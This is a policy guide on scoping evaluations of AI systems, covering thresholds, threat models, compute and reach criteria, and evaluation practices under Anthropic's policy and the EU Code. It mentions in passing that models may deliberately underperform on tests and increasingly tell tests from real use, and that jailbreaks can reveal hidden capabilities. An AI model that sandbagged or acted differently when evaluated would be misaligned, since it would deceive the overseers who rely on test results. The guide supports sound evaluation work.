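# Scoping evaluations of AI systems: deciding what to test before a detailed assessment

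## What a scoping evaluation is and what it has to establish

A scoping evaluation is a first, limited evaluation of an AI system that a policymaker uses to decide whether the system needs a detailed assessment, for which risks, and in how much depth. Typically, an official learns that a company is about to release a new model. The official has a few weeks, a small budget and perhaps a couple of technical staff, and other companies will release models before the year is out. The official can't test every model exhaustively, but testing none would be hard to defend if one turned out to help people build weapons.

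The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives some idea of the time and resources testing takes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes its members' practice. Developers can compare a new model with older ones on automated tests within days. Tests of particular dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Studies that simulate a whole attack take so many resources that developers may be unable to run them on every model. These timings are for companies testing their own models, so an outside official, who must first negotiate access, should expect to need longer.

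### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a *model* as a program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new content. A *system* is one or more models plus the components that make them usable, such as a chat interface, a content filter or a web browser. The difference matters because a company can put one model into several systems, and a harmful request that fails in one may succeed in another.

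A *capability* is what a model or system can do, and how well, under given conditions. A *propensity* is what a model tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write persuasive lies but rarely write one. Scoping evaluations mostly concern capabilities, because in misuse the harmful intent comes from the user. Propensities also matter when the concern is the model's own conduct, for instance when it works unsupervised for long periods.

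A *safeguard* is a measure meant to keep a system from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Evaluators can test a model with or without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes "maximal capability evaluations", which aim to measure the most a model can do, from "safeguard evaluations", which measure how much harmful capability remains with the safeguards in place.

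A *benchmark* is a standardized test with a fixed set of tasks, which makes it easy to repeat and to compare results across models. In *red-teaming*, people search for ways to make a system fail or misbehave. It is slower, but it can find problems that nobody thought to write a test question about.

*Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to bring out a model's best performance. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists examples from European guidance: more computing time per answer, supporting software and tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and better prompts. Under the same guidance, evaluators should match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A test with one plain prompt may therefore be a poor guide to what a patient attacker could get the model to do.

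Anyone who reads test results also needs a way to describe the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) collects existing terms for this without prescribing a fixed procedure. Four of them are especially useful for scoping. The *evaluation target* is the capability being measured and the reason for measuring it. The *task* is the specific problem that evaluators set. The *evaluated subject* is the exact system, including its version. The *operational context* covers the form of access, the settings, the tools and the budget of tokens or queries.

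A memo that reports only that a model "scored 45 percent in chemistry" gives an official almost nothing to act on. If the memo also states the target (troubleshooting a chemical synthesis), the task (200 multiple-choice questions), the subject (the public chat version) and the context (one attempt per question with no web access), the official can see that the evaluation did not test open-ended work, repeated attempts or a version without refusal training.

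### Two stages

In a scoping evaluation, staff gather what is already known about a model and run a few quick tests. If a serious possibility of danger remains, the model goes on to a detailed assessment, which uses realistic tasks, expert testers, thorough attempts to draw out the model's capabilities, and sometimes studies in which people attempt a task with and without the model.

The main reason to split the work this way is to save staff time. In an invented but plausible example, an agency hears of 20 new models in a year, and a scoping evaluation takes one staff-week while a detailed assessment takes 20. Assessing every model in detail takes 400 staff-weeks. Scoping all 20 and sending five on for detailed assessment takes 20 + 100 = 120, which saves 280 staff-weeks, but the agency may miss dangerous capabilities in the other 15 models. If three of the 20 have a dangerous capability,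 and scoping catches each with probability 0.9 independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may prefer to send too many models on, since overlooking a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, adopted in May 2025, illustrates the two stages. Staff first ran a "preliminary assessment" to find out whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing. A model met this standard if its gain on automated tests in areas relevant to risk was worth at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The increase in effective compute is the factor by which the company would have had to scale up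 the older model's training to get the same gain, so it includes better algorithms as well as more computation. For example, a model with 2.5 times the training computation and algorithmic improvements worth another factor of 1.6 would just meet the threshold, since 2.5 × 1.6 = 4. A designated officer could also order full testing at discretion. If none of these conditions applied, testing ended with the preliminary assessment.

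A model over the line went on to a "comprehensive assessment", which Anthropic aimed to finish in about a month. Staff had to set out threat models, which describe who could cause harm with the model and by which steps. They also had to produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, try to elicit those skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, and forecast how results might change before the next round. If they could not make the case, Anthropic committed to acting as though the model had crossed the capability threshold, the level at which the risk calls for stronger protection.

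The preliminary assessment compared each model with a predecessor, so it inherited any mistake in the predecessor's assessment. The company adopted the six-month rule as a stopgap because it had no measure of how much elicitation had improved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, has no section for either stage. The policy relies on Risk Reports, and in it the company concedes that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

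The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code under the EU's AI Act, connects the two stages differently. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Signatories commit to running "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated ones, at chosen points in a model's life, and to broadening or deepening their assessment depending on the results. But they must also complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market, whatever the lighter tests found, though they need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. The lighter tests therefore mainly affect how closely a provider examines a model between full assessments, whereas under Anthropic's 2025 policy a preliminary test could excuse a model from the detailed stage.

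Company documents also use "two-stage" in another sense. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) uses it for third-party assessments that first examine what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Both stages can be long and costly.

### What the official should know at the end

The most pressing question is whether the system needs a detailed assessment at all. A "no" should rest on a rule-out, a justified conclusion that the model lacks a given capability and needs no further testing for it now. Often the tests are inconclusive. The model may answer nearly every question correctly, so that the test can no longer measure its ability, or refuse so many that the score mostly reflects refusals. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, treat an inconclusive result as grounds for a more demanding test, and an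 equally cautious official would treat an inconclusive scoping evaluation as grounds for a detailed assessment.

The official also needs to know which risks the answer covers, because nobody can rule out danger in general. Anthropic's 2025 policy had separate thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for the automation of AI research, and monitored cyberattack risk without setting a threshold. A model can be far from the first threshold and close to the second. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers skip capability assessment for models trained with less than a certain amount of computation, but make exceptions for cases such as models trained mainly on biological sequences. Such a specialized model could do poorly on general tests and still warrant review by a biologist.

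A scoping evaluation also has to establish the deployment context, meaning who uses the system, through what access, with which tools and safeguards, and for what purpose. A company can run a model inside a customer-service assistant, where it receives only customers' questions and filters check its replies. If the company publishes the same model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone with modest skill can download them and train the model not to refuse. A scoping result for the assistant therefore does not carry over to the downloadable model. Signatories of the European Commission's Code accept a similar point, that an assessment should consider, as far as one can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs.

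If the answer is "assess further", the official needs to know which tests to run and what access to the model they require. Access matters because a refusal can hide a capability that a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the safeguards) would reveal. Some developers therefore keep versions for testing that refuse fewer requests. The Code's signatories promise a number of outside evaluators access to such a version after release, along with the model's written intermediate reasoning where it exists.

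The choice of tests depends on what stands between the model and the harm. If experts think novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill, testers can check whether the model guides a novice through laboratory procedures. If testers find no obstacle that would remain even with the model's help, the Frontier Model Forum considers a simulation of the whole threat more suitable. An official with three weeks left can still commission the laboratory-skills test, but the simulation probably has to wait for a larger budget.

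The last item on the list, and the easiest to leave out of a short memo, is what remains unknown. This includes the risks nobody tested and the elicitation methods nobody tried. A low score is weak evidence by itself, since poor prompting or deliberate underperformance by the model can also produce one. Results also become outdated as users find better ways to prompt and equip a model after its release, so some developers give their findings a limited period of validity. The Code's signatories have to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a risk would no longer hold. An official could do the same in one sentence, such as "This conclusion applies to the March version without web access, and lapses when the company adds tools or after six months."

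### Names for the first stage

Companies and regulators use several names for this stage, and the names do not mean quite the same thing.

| Name | Where it comes from | When it happens | What the result can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Anthropic's 2025 policy | On new models, and on existing ones as needed | End testing, if the model is not notably more capable than the last one to have full testing |
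| Lighter-touch evaluation | European Commission's Code | At set points, such as an amount of training computation or a widening of user access | Broaden or deepen the assessment, but not replace the full one before release |
| Early warning evaluation, or leading indicators assessment | Developers; the second name is from the Frontier Model Forum | Repeatedly, often during training | Flag a jump in capability while there is time to act |
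| Screening evaluation | Mougan and colleagues | Before more demanding tests | Count against a risk if the model fails; show little if it succeeds |

The first two names describe steps in a company's procedure. An early warning evaluation is defined more by its timing, so the same benchmark could serve as one in March and as part of a final assessment in June. "Screening evaluation" describes a property of the test itself. Mougan and colleagues apply the name to HonestCyberEval, in which evaluators show a model the code segments that contain planted flaws. A model that cannot exploit a flaw with that much help is unlikely to manage without it, but success with the help proves little about real attacks. When a company reports that its model "passed", it helps to know which of these evaluations it ran, because passing may mean that the model did no better than last year's or that it failed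 an easy test.

"Scoping evaluation" is a label for the practice these names share, and it is broader than any one of them. It covers screening tests and evidence that requires no testing by the official, such as the developer's documentation, the amount of training computation and reports of misuse. There is no agreed protocol for officials to follow. Mougan and colleagues, who include staff of the European Commission's AI Office, found that regulators lack clear, scientifically grounded ways to determine when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. An official who runs a scoping evaluation today is exercising judgment with the help of some tests, and should describe it that way.

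### Certificates and impact evaluations

A scoping evaluation supports a narrow claim, roughly "we found no reason to test this version further for this risk at present". This is much weaker than a certificate of safety, which would tell the public that a system is fit for use. The nearest thing to a certificate in current practice is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Developers typically write safety cases themselves, and they need far more evidence than a few quick tests can provide.

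Even thorough testing before release has limits. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so pre-release testing could miss a dangerous capability. The wording of a scoping result therefore matters. A company has a strong incentive to quote "no further assessment needed" as an endorsement, and an official who leaves out the version, the risk and the date makes it easier to do so.

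An *impact evaluation* measures the effects of a system that people already use. For example, a school authority might compare the exam results of pupils with and without an AI tutor. Carro and colleagues leave such studies out of their framework because evaluators usually work with human subjects, treat the system's help as an intervention and measure what difference it makes in a real setting. The official cannot do an impact evaluation yet because nobody is using the new model.

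The distinction is a little less clear for *uplift studies*, in which people attempt a task with or without a model's help so that researchers can measure the difference. Such a study also needs participants and a comparison group, but researchers can run it under controlled conditions before release, and it belongs to the detailed assessment. Evidence from real use can also give an official reason to scope a model again. Signatories of the European Commission's Code have to consider serious incidents and monitoring after release when they decide whether to assess a model more deeply. If criminals turn out to be using a released model to break into networks, the official should scope it again, even if it could not complete any of the quick tests the year before.

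## From the policy decision to the capabilities worth testing

Before choosing any test, the official has to work out which capabilities would change the decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps for doing this. The evaluator names the decision and the person who will use the result, builds threat models, turns them into risk scenarios, derives the capabilities those scenarios depend on, and sets the level at which each becomes dangerous. The team worked at Pattern Labs (now Irregular), which sells evaluations to AI developers and governments. They offer the steps as practitioners' advice and leave experimental validation to future work.

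In the running example, a decision-maker has to allow or refuse the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could enable software developers with no cybersecurity training to attack critical infrastructure. Taken literally, the worry covers every such developer, every kind of infrastructure and every kind of attack, which is more than anyone could test in a few weeks.

### The decision and its user

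The evaluator starts by asking whether the test results will be the only basis for the decision, and who will read them. An automatic rule that turns a score into a verdict needs an unambiguous score, while experts can also use partial successes and odd failures. In the example, experts analyse the results and then decide. The decision-maker cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction, so the evaluator can leave out infrastructure abroad and attacks on equipment that operators won't install within the year.

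NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that test AI, likewise starts with the reason for evaluating. Ranking five models requires questions on which their scores differ, while finding out whether one model would help a hacker requires questions related to hacking, even if all five models would score the same.

The one-year horizon suits a system that the company runs on its own servers and can withdraw. An official may need a longer one if the company publishes the model's weights, because copies will still be in circulation when the year is over and the official can't take the approval back.

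### Threat models and risk scenarios

Gekker and colleagues call a category of threat a *threat model* and a specific case of it a *risk scenario*, which includes details such as the type of target and the time frame. In one of their threat models, AI helps cybersecurity experts build weapons that only states could build before. In a matching risk scenario, an expert uses an AI system to develop malware comparable to Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and attacks a nuclear reactor out of personal resentment.

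In the running example, the evaluator asks which sectors matter, whether the developers already know the infrastructure, and whether they work there. The earlier answers settle some of this. For example, a jurisdiction without nuclear plants doesn't need a nuclear scenario. The decision-maker keeps every type of infrastructure that does exist there, but worries only about insiders, meaning developers whom the operators employ. This leaves much less to test, because an outsider has to find a target, learn how it works and break in before doing any damage, while an employee has already done most of this through their job.

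Gekker and colleagues don't write out a scenario for the example, but one might read: "Within the next year, a developer at a regional water company, angry about a missed promotion, uses a chatbot to write code that spreads from an office computer to the servers that schedule pumping, and wipes them." An engineer at the water company could say whether this is plausible and what the developer would find hard. The question "Could AI threaten our water supply?" would be much harder to answer usefully.

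Narrowing the tests to employees leaves out outsiders, who will be able to use the same system on the day of its release. If the tests find nothing, that result applies only to employees. NAAIMES advises evaluators to specify the scope of what they measure and to acknowledge what they have excluded. Here the memo should list outside attackers as untested, and the official should have a reason for leaving them out, such as another agency already looking at them. A scenario also requires some idea of what people will do with the system, which the official may not have for a new general-purpose model.

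### Critical capabilities

Most threat models involve several capabilities, and testing all of them wastes effort on skills that the attacker has already or could easily get. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving priority to those that would make a critical difference to an attacker's ability to cause harm. They typically find three kinds:

- Bottlenecks, which the attacker can't do without and doesn't have. A thief with stolen files but no way to decrypt them is stuck at a bottleneck.
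- The hardest parts of the work, such as finding an unknown flaw in software that many experts have already checked.
- Capabilities that allow scaling, such as writing a different, convincing fraudulent message to each of 10,000 employees.

The kinds overlap, and an evaluator doesn't need to decide which one applies. They are mainly useful as prompts for an expert who has been asked what to test and would otherwise list everything.

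In the running example, the evaluator doesn't need to test general programming skill, because the attackers are software developers. Basic knowledge of the infrastructure and external reconnaissance (gathering information about a target from outside) can also be left out, because the developers work there. They lack skill in carrying out a cyberattack. Gekker and colleagues settle on *lateral movement*, which means getting from a computer the attacker controls to more important ones on the same network while keeping the ability to run malicious code. The evaluator has now narrowed the topic of AI and critical infrastructure to one skill to test. A task that any model with this skill could do can serve as a first test that takes little effort to run.

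How finely to divide a capability is partly a matter of convenience. "Finding software vulnerabilities" could be one capability or a dozen, one for each type of flaw. Gekker and colleagues advise choosing the division that makes testing efficient and fits the policy decision.

An official will usually pick existing tests rather than build new ones, and the danger is that a test may not measure what its name suggests. Several teams have measured models' hacking skill with challenges from CSAW, a cybersecurity competition in which contestants search for a hidden piece of text. In one challenge, the contestant must find a path through a maze stored inside a neural network, which a standard search algorithm can do. A model could earn points for the maze without being any closer to moving through a water company's network. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures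 the capability directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts some later outcome. If the benchmark is only related, they should use threat models and subject experts to justify the connection.

The threat model also affects the scoring. If the worry is a model that attacks on its own, it makes sense to count only complete successes. In the running example, the attacker is a person with the model's help. A model that gets 90 percent of the way and fails at the last step scores zero on a pass/fail test, yet that person might be able to finish the job. Credit for each sub-task better shows how much the model would help.

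Choosing which capability is critical still depends largely on expert opinion. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is an agenda drawn from more than 20 experts and leaders in industry, government and civil society. Its priorities include analytical frameworks that connect AI capabilities to their effects on cybersecurity and society. An official who needs an answer this month will have to ask two or three specialists and write down their reasons.

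### Capability thresholds

The last step before choosing tests is to decide what level of capability would be too high. Gekker and colleagues describe two starting points. The evaluator can work back from a level of risk that the decision-maker finds unacceptable, or compare the model with what attackers can already do. By the second approach, a model that only repeats what the developer could find with a web search adds little, even if the information is alarming.

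Whatever the starting point, they want a threshold to meet three requirements. It should be reasonably convenient to measure. It should correspond closely enough to the threat that someone can explain why a model at this level makes the harm more likely. And it should be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who look at the results will agree on whether the model has crossed it. They therefore prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds, since experts who agree about what a model did may still disagree about the chance of a disaster.

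In the running example, code that basic security software would catch poses little threat to a monitored network. One possible threshold is therefore that the system can write code that moves laterally from inside the network and that standard security products would probably miss. This threshold is closely tied to the threat, but experts could argue at length about what "standard" and "probably" mean. Gekker and colleagues then propose a numerical threshold, which is that the system's code achieves lateral movement and causes damage, such as wiping the server it runs on, 10 percent of the time. The evaluator can test the code against security products that meet the certification required of infrastructure in the jurisdiction and that operators use now or will use within the year.

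They don't derive the 10 percent, and whether it is strict or lax depends on the scenario. If failed attempts go unnoticed and each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.1, a developer who tries seven times has about a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁷), and 22 tries raise the chance to about 90 percent. If the first failure alerts the security team, the developer gets only one try and the chance stays at 10 percent. An engineer who knows how the operators monitor their networks could say which case is closer.

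The threshold also determines how much testing the official has to pay for. A model that succeeds exactly 10 percent of the time will fail all of 20 test runs with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12 percent, so 20 straight failures don't rule out a 10 percent success rate. With 50 runs the probability falls to about 0.5 percent. More runs won't solve a second problem, which is that the threshold applies to code the model writes alone, while in the scenario a professional developer corrects the code. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time alone might do much better with a developer's help, which is a reason to set the threshold lower or to include some tests in which a developer works with the model.

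Gekker and colleagues want these arguments to take place at the design stage. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights organisation, gives the same advice, because evaluators who haven't fixed a threshold beforehand can explain away an unwelcome result. Bogen also describes a dispute that arose late, when an independent monitor was examining whether the lending company Upstart could use an equally accurate model with less disparate impact, meaning a smaller gap in outcomes between groups of applicants. The monitor and the company reached an impasse over the method because they disagreed about how the measurements should handle statistical uncertainty. An official can prevent a similar dispute by stating the number of runs and the margin of error along with the threshold.

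### How wide to make the question

These steps produce a narrow question, but an official may want an even narrower or much wider one. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes checking a developer's claims about a system from evaluating the system against criteria independent of those claims.

Checking a developer's claim is attractive when time is short. Suppose the documentation states that a model completed none of 40 lateral-movement tasks. The official can ask for the tasks and settings, rerun a sample, and get something close to a yes or no. NTIA points out that US federal and state consumer protection law also provides a clear remedy for false commercial claims. But the developer chooses what to claim. If its documentation covers biology but not hacking, the official has no hacking claim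 to check, and even honest claims may cover only the tests the developer expected to pass. Claim checking therefore suits an official who already has a list of critical capabilities and finds a precise claim about one of them. For the rest of the list, the official needs independent criteria. An agency buying a system for its own use can take them from its own goals. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards institute, sets out a four-stage method for doing that.

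Bogen arranges assessments by the breadth of their question, in four categories along a continuous spectrum:

| Scope | What the assessors ask | When it suits a policymaker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | What harms could this system cause, including ones that nobody has listed? | The technology is new or general-purpose, or existing methods have settled too early on a few harms | Results are hard to defend as rigorous, and assessors can steer away from awkward topics |
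| Structured | How does the system fare on each item of an agreed list of harms? | Several teams or agencies need to cover the same ground and compare results | The list may lack a harm peculiar to this system |
| Focused | How does one particular harm come about, in the technology and among the people who use it? | The harm is known and the official needs to understand it well enough to act | It takes time, staff and varied expertise |
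| Specific | Does the system cross a set line on a set measure? | The result will trigger or withhold a definite action | Assessors miss whatever the measure leaves out |

Evaluators are strongly drawn to specific questions, partly because answering them gets results. Gender Shades measured how often commercial systems misidentified gender in faces, broken down by gender and skin tone. The researchers' concerns about facial analysis went well beyond error rates, but they credit this one measure with pushing three major providers to reduce the gaps substantially. A general essay on the harms of facial analysis probably wouldn't have had that effect.

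In a scoping evaluation, assessors can go through an agreed list of risks to avoid missing an obvious one, then ask a specific question about each risk that seems plausible. A focused inquiry usually takes too long at this stage and belongs in the detailed assessment. Working from a list still leaves out harms that aren't on it, and Bogen recommends that assessors always supplement specific work with more exploratory inquiry.

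### Results that a policymaker can use

Testing a well-chosen capability can still produce a result that nobody acts on. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on the work of the US think tank RAND, Wei (2025) makes three recommendations about this problem.

The first concerns which capability to focus on. Evaluators should ask whether demonstrating a capability would get policymakers' attention and whether policymakers could then act on it, for example through export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. Wei accepts that this may mean testing a capability that isn't the most worrying one in isolation. Gekker and colleagues instead choose the capability that matters most to the attacker. The two approaches differ less if the official has named the decision at the outset, because capabilities that bear on no available decision have already been ruled out. They still differ somewhat,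 because an evaluator who follows policymakers' existing concerns will tend to find out more about dangers policymakers already have in mind.

RAND's team recommends balancing realism against the resources a test requires. It arranges methods on a ladder that rises from multiple-choice tests to questions with free-text answers, long multi-step tasks and, at the top, human uplift studies. Each rung is more realistic than the one below and takes more money, time and expertise. In the running example, a multiple-choice test could show whether a model knows what lateral movement is, but testing whether the model can carry it out requires a long task on a test network. A scoping evaluation will mostly use the lower rungs, so the official should avoid describing its results as if they came from the higher ones.

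Finally, Wei recommends that evaluators present the score with a concrete account of the risk, a threshold, and the measures the policymaker could take, because policymakers may have only a minute to read a one-page summary. For example, an evaluator could write, "The model succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts, above the 10 percent level we agreed in March, so we recommend a detailed assessment before release."

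Wei also warns about a series of releases that are each only slightly more dangerous than the one before. If every release is 1.5 times as capable as the last on some measure, no single step looks dramatic, but the fourth is about five times (1.5⁴) as capable as the starting point. The official should therefore compare each model with a fixed threshold or with the last model that had a detailed assessment, as Anthropic did under its 2025 policy.

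### Threats that nobody has modelled

One objection to this approach is that evaluators who start from known threats will find only those, and there is some evidence that the field has this problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk they could detect. Of these, 170 tested for predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 searched for new variants of risks that researchers already understood, and five dealt with problems well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks. Only two could reveal risks that nobody had anticipated.

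These counts probably overstate the gap in testing as a whole. A benchmark's fixed tasks nearly always test for something its designers had in mind, and much open-ended testing is done through red-teaming, which may never become a benchmark. OpenAI, for instance, instructed red-teamers testing GPT-4o to look for novel risks as well as attack existing safeguards. Still, an official who builds a scoping evaluation from public benchmarks will reproduce the imbalance that Yu and colleagues describe.

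Gekker and colleagues anticipate the objection. They concede that defining every threat model beforehand is often unfeasible, and recommend refining the threat models repeatedly as the set of tests develops. This partly answers the objection, but it depends on where the new information comes from. Tests of lateral movement may show that the threshold was too high or that the model gets stuck at an unexpected step. They are unlikely to reveal that the model is very good at persuading a colleague to hand over a password, because they don't test that ability.

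So the reply works only if evaluators also do some open-ended testing and use what they find to update the threat models. Companies' published policies give little sign of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored between 0 and 10 percent on having a process for identifying new kinds of risk, where 10 percent means a policy barely acknowledges the matter. None committed to using red-teaming findings to update its risk models.

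Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the policies commit companies to, and companies may do more in practice. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the researchers gave it no credit because they couldn't tell from its policy whether the practice had continued. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what companies do, but fairly good evidence that an outside official can't assume companies have done this exploration. A template for company safety frameworks from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour alongside the lighter and full evaluations.

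The simplest remedy is to reserve a fixed share of every scoping evaluation for open exploration. One day in five seems about right, though this is a judgement not based on any study. An agency that spends one staff-week scoping each of 20 models a year would then spend 20 staff-days on exploration. The share should be fixed because exploration yields no score, which makes it the easiest thing to cut when a deadline approaches. It could reasonably be larger for a model with a new kind of tool or input, and smaller for a minor update.

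On that day, people from different fields would use the system without a script, with the tools it will have after release, and note anything harmful or surprising that the existing threat models don't cover. If someone finds that the model is good at extracting passwords from colleagues, the official writes a new threat model and follows the same steps to derive a capability and a threshold from it, so that the next model can be tested for it specifically. A day without findings shows very little, so the official shouldn't use it to strike a risk off the list. Bogen warns that organisations can cite an incomplete exploratory exercise to justify deployment, so the memo should give the hours spent and the participants' expertise.

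## Choosing which models to test: compute, reach and general capability

Working from a policy decision down to one critical capability takes days of expert time, so an official can't do it for every released model. The official has to exclude some models before anyone tests for a particular risk. At that point only general indicators are available: how much computation training took, how many people use the model, what data the developer trained it on, whether the weights are public, and how well the model does on broad tests. Most of these are easy to obtain, but an official who relied on any one of them would miss some kind of dangerous model.

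### Training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of serious harm across a whole society, if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may argue that its model is an exception.

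According to Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

They argue for using compute largely because a developer can estimate it with a simple calculation before training starts, when there is no finished model to test and there are no users to count. A company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without disclosing trade secrets. The figure also rises with the developer's spending, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply. Compute is connected to risk through *scaling laws*, the observed pattern that models make smaller prediction errors as their training compute grows. Smaller errors tend to go with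 greater capability, which makes a model more useful to an attacker and more widely relied upon.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and to base the choice of protective measures on evaluations. A scoping official needs the same kind of filter. The threshold should be fairly low, because scoping a harmless model takes the invented agency only one staff-week.

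However, a fixed compute threshold selects different models over time. Heim and Koessler report that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer whose largest model takes 10²⁴ operations to train will cross 10²⁵ in about 20 months, and more and more models will exceed the threshold. Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched three years later by one that took about 1.25 × 10²⁴, which would fall below the threshold.

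Experts and legislators also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only *pretraining*, the initial run in which a model learns to predict text, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent. In Recital 111 of the Act, EU legislators also included fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model pretrained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations and then improved by the equivalent of a factor of five would perform like one trained with 10²⁵, but a count of pretraining alone would miss the improvement.

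Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, weakens the indicator further. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's ability without repeating its training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow the American labs so closely. Besides distilling, Chinese labs adopt efficiency gains that US labs have already proved. Some of the half-year they gain by following won't show up in a compute figure.

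Training compute also excludes the compute used to run the model. A *reasoning model* works through many steps before it answers, and a user can pay for more steps or more attempts. The testing company Vals recently tested models on breaking into simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report on the tests, one attempt with an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, and one with a restricted OpenAI model cost $17 to $46. At those prices, one attempt with OpenAI's model cost as much as five to 23 attempts with DeepSeek's. An official should ask for the maximum number of steps and attempts a user can buy, as well as the training compute.

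In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AI safety laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as their threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in one training run.

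Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, so the disclosure supports a position it already held. But a lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, which makes the claim more credible. The disclosure doesn't show that the EU's threshold has failed, since a model well below 10²⁶ can still be above 10²⁵. Kaplan also thinks computing power is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later training use so much of it. An official could therefore give some priority to companies with a lot of computing power, even when a particular model used little.

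### Reach and the other criteria in Annex XIII

Under Article 51(1), the Commission can also place a model below the compute line in the EU's stricter regime, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The table lists those criteria as legislators adopted them in 2024, with a judgement on what each adds for someone deciding what to test.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | When an official can learn it | What it could catch that a compute line misses |
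|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) | Before release, if the developer discloses it | Little, since larger models usually take more computation |
| Quality or size of the training data | Before release, if the developer discloses it | A small model with unusually good or sensitive data |
| Training compute, or an estimate from cost, time or energy use | Before or during training | A model whose developer gives no exact figure |
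| Types of input and output, such as biological sequences | From the developer's description | A specialised scientific model |
| Benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | After training | A model that gained its ability from distillation or later training |
| Reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed from 10,000 registered business users | After release | A modest model that many firms depend on |
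| Number of registered end users | After release | A popular consumer product |

*Reach*, the number of people and firms that use a model, matters most for harms that grow with use. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerously wrong medical answer a week for every million users. With 100 million users it would give 100 a week, and with 10,000 users about one every two years. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers because a widely used model can do a lot of harm without being especially capable.

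Reach is of little help in identifying models at risk of rare, deliberate misuse. A model with only 200 users would not raise concern on reach alone, even if one of them wanted to build a weapon. A new model also has no users to count. If the company plans to put it into a product that already has many users, the official can use the product's current figures as a fair forecast. For downloadable models there may be no count at all, since nobody has to register to run a copy.

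### Specialised training data

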